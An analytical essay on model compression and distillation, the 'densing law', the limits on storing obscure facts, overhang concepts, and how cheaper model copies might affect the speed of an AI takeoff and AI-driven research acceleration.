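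When a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training until the amount of data or computation reaches a threshold, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training does at least as well. If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, using all the computation to train the student directly works better. Distillation therefore lets developers reuse a compute-intensive model with little further computation, but someone still has to train that model first.

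### Fewer weights for the same score

Small language models have improved quickly, and distillation is only one reason. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, trained reference models of several sizes and fitted curves that predict test scores from size. They define a model's effective size as the number of weights a reference model would need to match its score, and its capability density as

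density = effective size / actual size

A model with 4 billion weights that scores as well as a 12-billion-weight reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, rising from below 0.1 for Llama-1 in February 2023 to about 3 for models such as Gemma-2-9B. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the published version of this analysis covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

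Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise to more and better training data. Llama-1 learned from 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 from 15 trillion. So the densing law mostly describes developers training new models that make better use of a given number of weights. This is evidence that the old models had spare capacity, not that they had hidden skills.

Compressing finished models usually lowered their density. Nvidia's Minitron method prunes a model and then distills the original into what remains. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, made this way from an 8-billion-weight Llama model, was less dense than the original, so its effective size fell by a larger factor than its number of weights did. Two smaller Llama-3.2 models and Gemma-2-2B were also less dense than the models they came from. Of the compressed models tested, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original.

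If pruning removed only idle weights, density would rise. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers trained the compressed models too little afterward, which would mean that these models also had unused capacity. Minitron may still be a good way to build a small model. Busbridge and colleagues list it among the projects in which distillation produced better models than ordinary pretraining did. Their comparison is with other small models, while Xiao and colleagues compare the compressed model with its larger parent.

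Measured density also depends on which benchmarks are used. Xiao and colleagues used five common ones and acknowledge that some developers train their models with such benchmarks in mind. The same problem affects Epoch AI's estimates of how soon small models catch up. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. In an analysis archived by Longterm Wiki, Epoch puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. It warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests.

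Models that run on laptops have improved similarly. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best score on an index of several benchmarks for a model running on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months.

### Facts take up space

Recall of obscure facts has not followed this trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests models on 1,400 questions, many about little-known researchers or the founding years of minor institutions. A model cannot work out a founding year by reasoning, so it has to store it. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes roughly nine bits, however good the training method.

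Bojie Li's paper compared 100 open models released at different times. At a given model size, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. It would have risen by about 15 points a year if the densing law applied to these facts. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token, which fits the earlier evidence that inactive experts store facts too.

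Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis on an earlier version of the data. The trend stayed flat in all their checks, including one that allowed for differences between developers, but Li's estimates of the sizes of closed models did not hold up. When they removed ambiguous or incorrect questions and corrected a scoring problem, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion, and they don't trust the new figure either. They also consider the densing law "very suspect", but point out that Li's result doesn't refute it, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover obscure facts.

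If a network can store only a few bits per weight, a distilled student with a tenth of its teacher's weights can hold about a tenth as many facts, like any other model of its size. Most common benchmarks would barely show the loss, just as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro score nearly the same on MMLU. A search tool can supply a missing fact when the student can form the right query, so the loss matters most when a task depends on connecting things that nobody has mentioned.

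### Hardware, algorithms and elicitation

A hardware overhang exists when the world already has far more computing power than a new kind of AI would need, so people could run it on a large scale as soon as it was invented. An algorithmic overhang exists when better methods are available or easy to find, but nobody is using them. An elicitation overhang exists when existing models have latent capability that better prompts, tools or light fine-tuning could bring out.

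*Are we in an AI overhang?*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, argues from unspent money and unused chips. It puts GPT-3's computing cost at $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment. The post suggests that GPT-3 could trigger projects 100 times larger within months. But DeepMind's Gopher, released the following year, used only about 1.6 times as much computation as GPT-3, so companies may take years to use an overhang even when they can afford to use it immediately.

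People sometimes use these terms differently. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* argues that the human brain learns from data far more efficiently than today's networks do, and that a handful of papers could describe the brain's method. The post's author agreed with a commenter who objected that others call this a hardware overhang, because the chips are ahead of the algorithms.

The evidence for an elicitation overhang comes from models that have already been trained. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, cites an analysis of improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, prompting and software that lets a model use tools. In particular areas, a single innovation often matched the gain from a fivefold increase in training computation, and occasionally the gain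 from a hundredfold increase. The gains from tiny weight updates also suggest that some models have unused capability.

Reasoning models may show what happens when developers draw on skills a model already has. Since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning training. Part of that gain probably came from bringing out existing skills, but reinforcement learning can also teach new skills, and reasoning models use more computation per answer. On this index, progress appears to have sped up rather than jumped all at once.

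Compression mainly adds to a hardware overhang, because it lets existing chips run more copies of a model. Compression methods that developers know about but have not applied would also be a form of algorithmic overhang. Neither kind of overhang shows how large the elicitation overhang is.

### Forty copies in place of one

Gwern's argument in *Neural Net Sparsity*, that a smaller or faster network can probably match any existing one, allows for savings of orders of magnitude. To see what this might mean in practice, take a model with 400 billion weights:

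| Version | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory | Copies in 800 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 billion | 16 | 800 gigabytes | 1 |
| Quantized | 400 billion | 4 | 200 gigabytes | 4 |
| Student, quantized | 40 billion | 4 | 20 gigabytes | 40 |

Forty students fit in the memory that the original model needed, but none is more capable than the original. They are likely to know fewer facts and may be worse at hard problems. Busbridge and colleagues observed students outperforming their teachers in some runs, but a developer who distills a model to a tenth of its size should not expect this.

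The fortyfold saving in memory also overstates the practical gain. A student with a tenth of the weights needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, so if arithmetic is the bottleneck, the same chips produce about ten times as much text, or somewhat more if they process four-bit numbers faster. A server can also run many conversations through one stored copy of the weights, so it doesn't need 40 copies to serve 40 people. If the developer trained the original in four bits, as Nvidia has done with a smaller model, the memory saving is only tenfold.

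If the student solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 40 copies working independently have a 33% chance of at least one success. That is a large gain if a program can check the answers, as it can for many coding tasks. Without a check, someone still has to pick the right answer out of 40. More attempts don't help if the student can never solve the problem. They also can't supply a missing fact, because all 40 copies have the same weights.

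Copies are most useful when the work divides into separate jobs, such as answering customers or searching many programs for security flaws. Forty students can do about 40 times as much of this work as one. Copies are less useful when each step depends on the last, so a proof that takes one copy 40 hours of continuous reasoning will not take 40 copies one hour. More copies therefore amount to more capability for some purposes, but a score on a single-answer test would not show it.

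Gwern's argument also assumes that a large network has reached the goal first. *Neural Net Sparsity* says that smaller networks usually cannot learn the task from scratch, perhaps because extra weights help training avoid poor solutions. That is doubtful as a general rule for language models, because Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training matched distillation when the student had enough data. Even so, a developer may not know that a small model can reach a goal, or how to train it to, until a large model has reached it.

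Compression is therefore more likely to affect how fast an ability spreads than when it first appears. If Epoch's estimate holds for dangerous skills, a developer that finds one in its best model may have only 6 to 12 months before people can run a model with similar scores at home. The lag could be longer for skills that depend on many obscure facts.

### Compression and the speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expect it to be fast because a developer could copy the first human-level model millions of times. The main objection is that running the first such model might require one of the world's largest computing clusters, and new data centers take years to build. The usual reply is that developers can distill, prune and quantize the model.

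*Are we in an AI overhang?* estimates that GPT-3 could write 500 pages for a dollar, so a model 1,000 times as expensive to run would cost $2 per page. That is cheap for a finished page, but if the model has to write thousands of pages of reasoning first, the finished page would cost thousands of dollars. Compression would lower the cost, and four-bit storage usually preserves most of a model's ability. Larger reductions are riskier, as the lower densities of Minitron and most other compressed models suggest.

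In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he assumes that people have already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient.

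He bases his estimate on the brain, which he thinks sends at most about 10¹⁴ signals through synapses per second, and he allows one arithmetic operation for each signal. A group of forecasters had given a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for their own definition of human-level AI, which is 3,000 times his figure. He also estimates that the brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits that cannot be compressed further, which would fit in 12.5 gigabytes.

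Byrnes is confident that the AI he describes will require important new ideas. His argument therefore supports the idea of a hardware overhang after a breakthrough, but it doesn't imply that anyone could match such AI by compressing today's models. He also considers the objection that a large cluster would always run a smarter AI than a gaming PC. He replies that some dangers, such as designing a pandemic, depend on an AI's absolute capability, so a stronger AI elsewhere might not prevent them.

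Eth and Davidson ask whether AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. They estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a frontier model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words per second. If training computation rises 100-fold, the best model size rises only about tenfold, so the computing power used for training can run about ten times as many copies. But if a model has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, 10 million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

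Their simplest model fits the question about copies closely, because in it AI researchers never get smarter, only cheaper to run. Each AI writes one paper a month, and after enough papers the efficiency of the software doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many AIs. What happens next depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find:

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
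|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Five doublings take about 26 months in the harder case, where progress slows, and about six months in the easier case, where it keeps accelerating. Progress slows if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the one before, and accelerates if it needs less than twice as many. From data on past software progress and the number of researchers behind it, Eth and Davidson conclude that acceleration is more likely. They acknowledge that a limited supply of chips for experiments and the time needed to train each new model would slow progress. The table also doesn't account for researchers duplicating some of one another's work when they work in parallel.

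Compression can supply only a few of these doublings. Going from 16 bits per weight to four doubles memory efficiency twice, and going to one bit, if a model could work that way, would double it only twice more. Distillation faces a similar limit for stored facts, but no obvious one for reasoning. A long acceleration would need new algorithms, and being able to prune today's networks easily does not provide them.

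Much of the saving is also part of past progress already. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, through competition, better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year for the same capability. These rates measure different things, but they are broadly similar:

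| What a given level of performance requires | Yearly reduction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 11-fold | Tsinghua University |
| Price | 5- to 10-fold | *The Price of Progress* |
| Training computation | 6-fold | Epoch AI |
| Computation for training or running | 4-fold | Eth and Davidson |

The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher figure. But a commenter notes that training computation has become a poorer measure of cost, because reasoning models can use a lot of computation after training.

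At the rate that Eth and Davidson estimate, a 40-fold saving takes a little under three years. Developers already distill and quantize their models, so adding the whole 40-fold saving to the past trend counts part of it twice. Only savings that developers have not yet made can push progress above the trend, and companies that pay to run models for many customers have good reason to make them early. A newly trained model may still be compressible. If AI research then accelerated, the change should be visible in test scores. In Epoch AI's simulations, a twofold speedup became detectable within two to three months.
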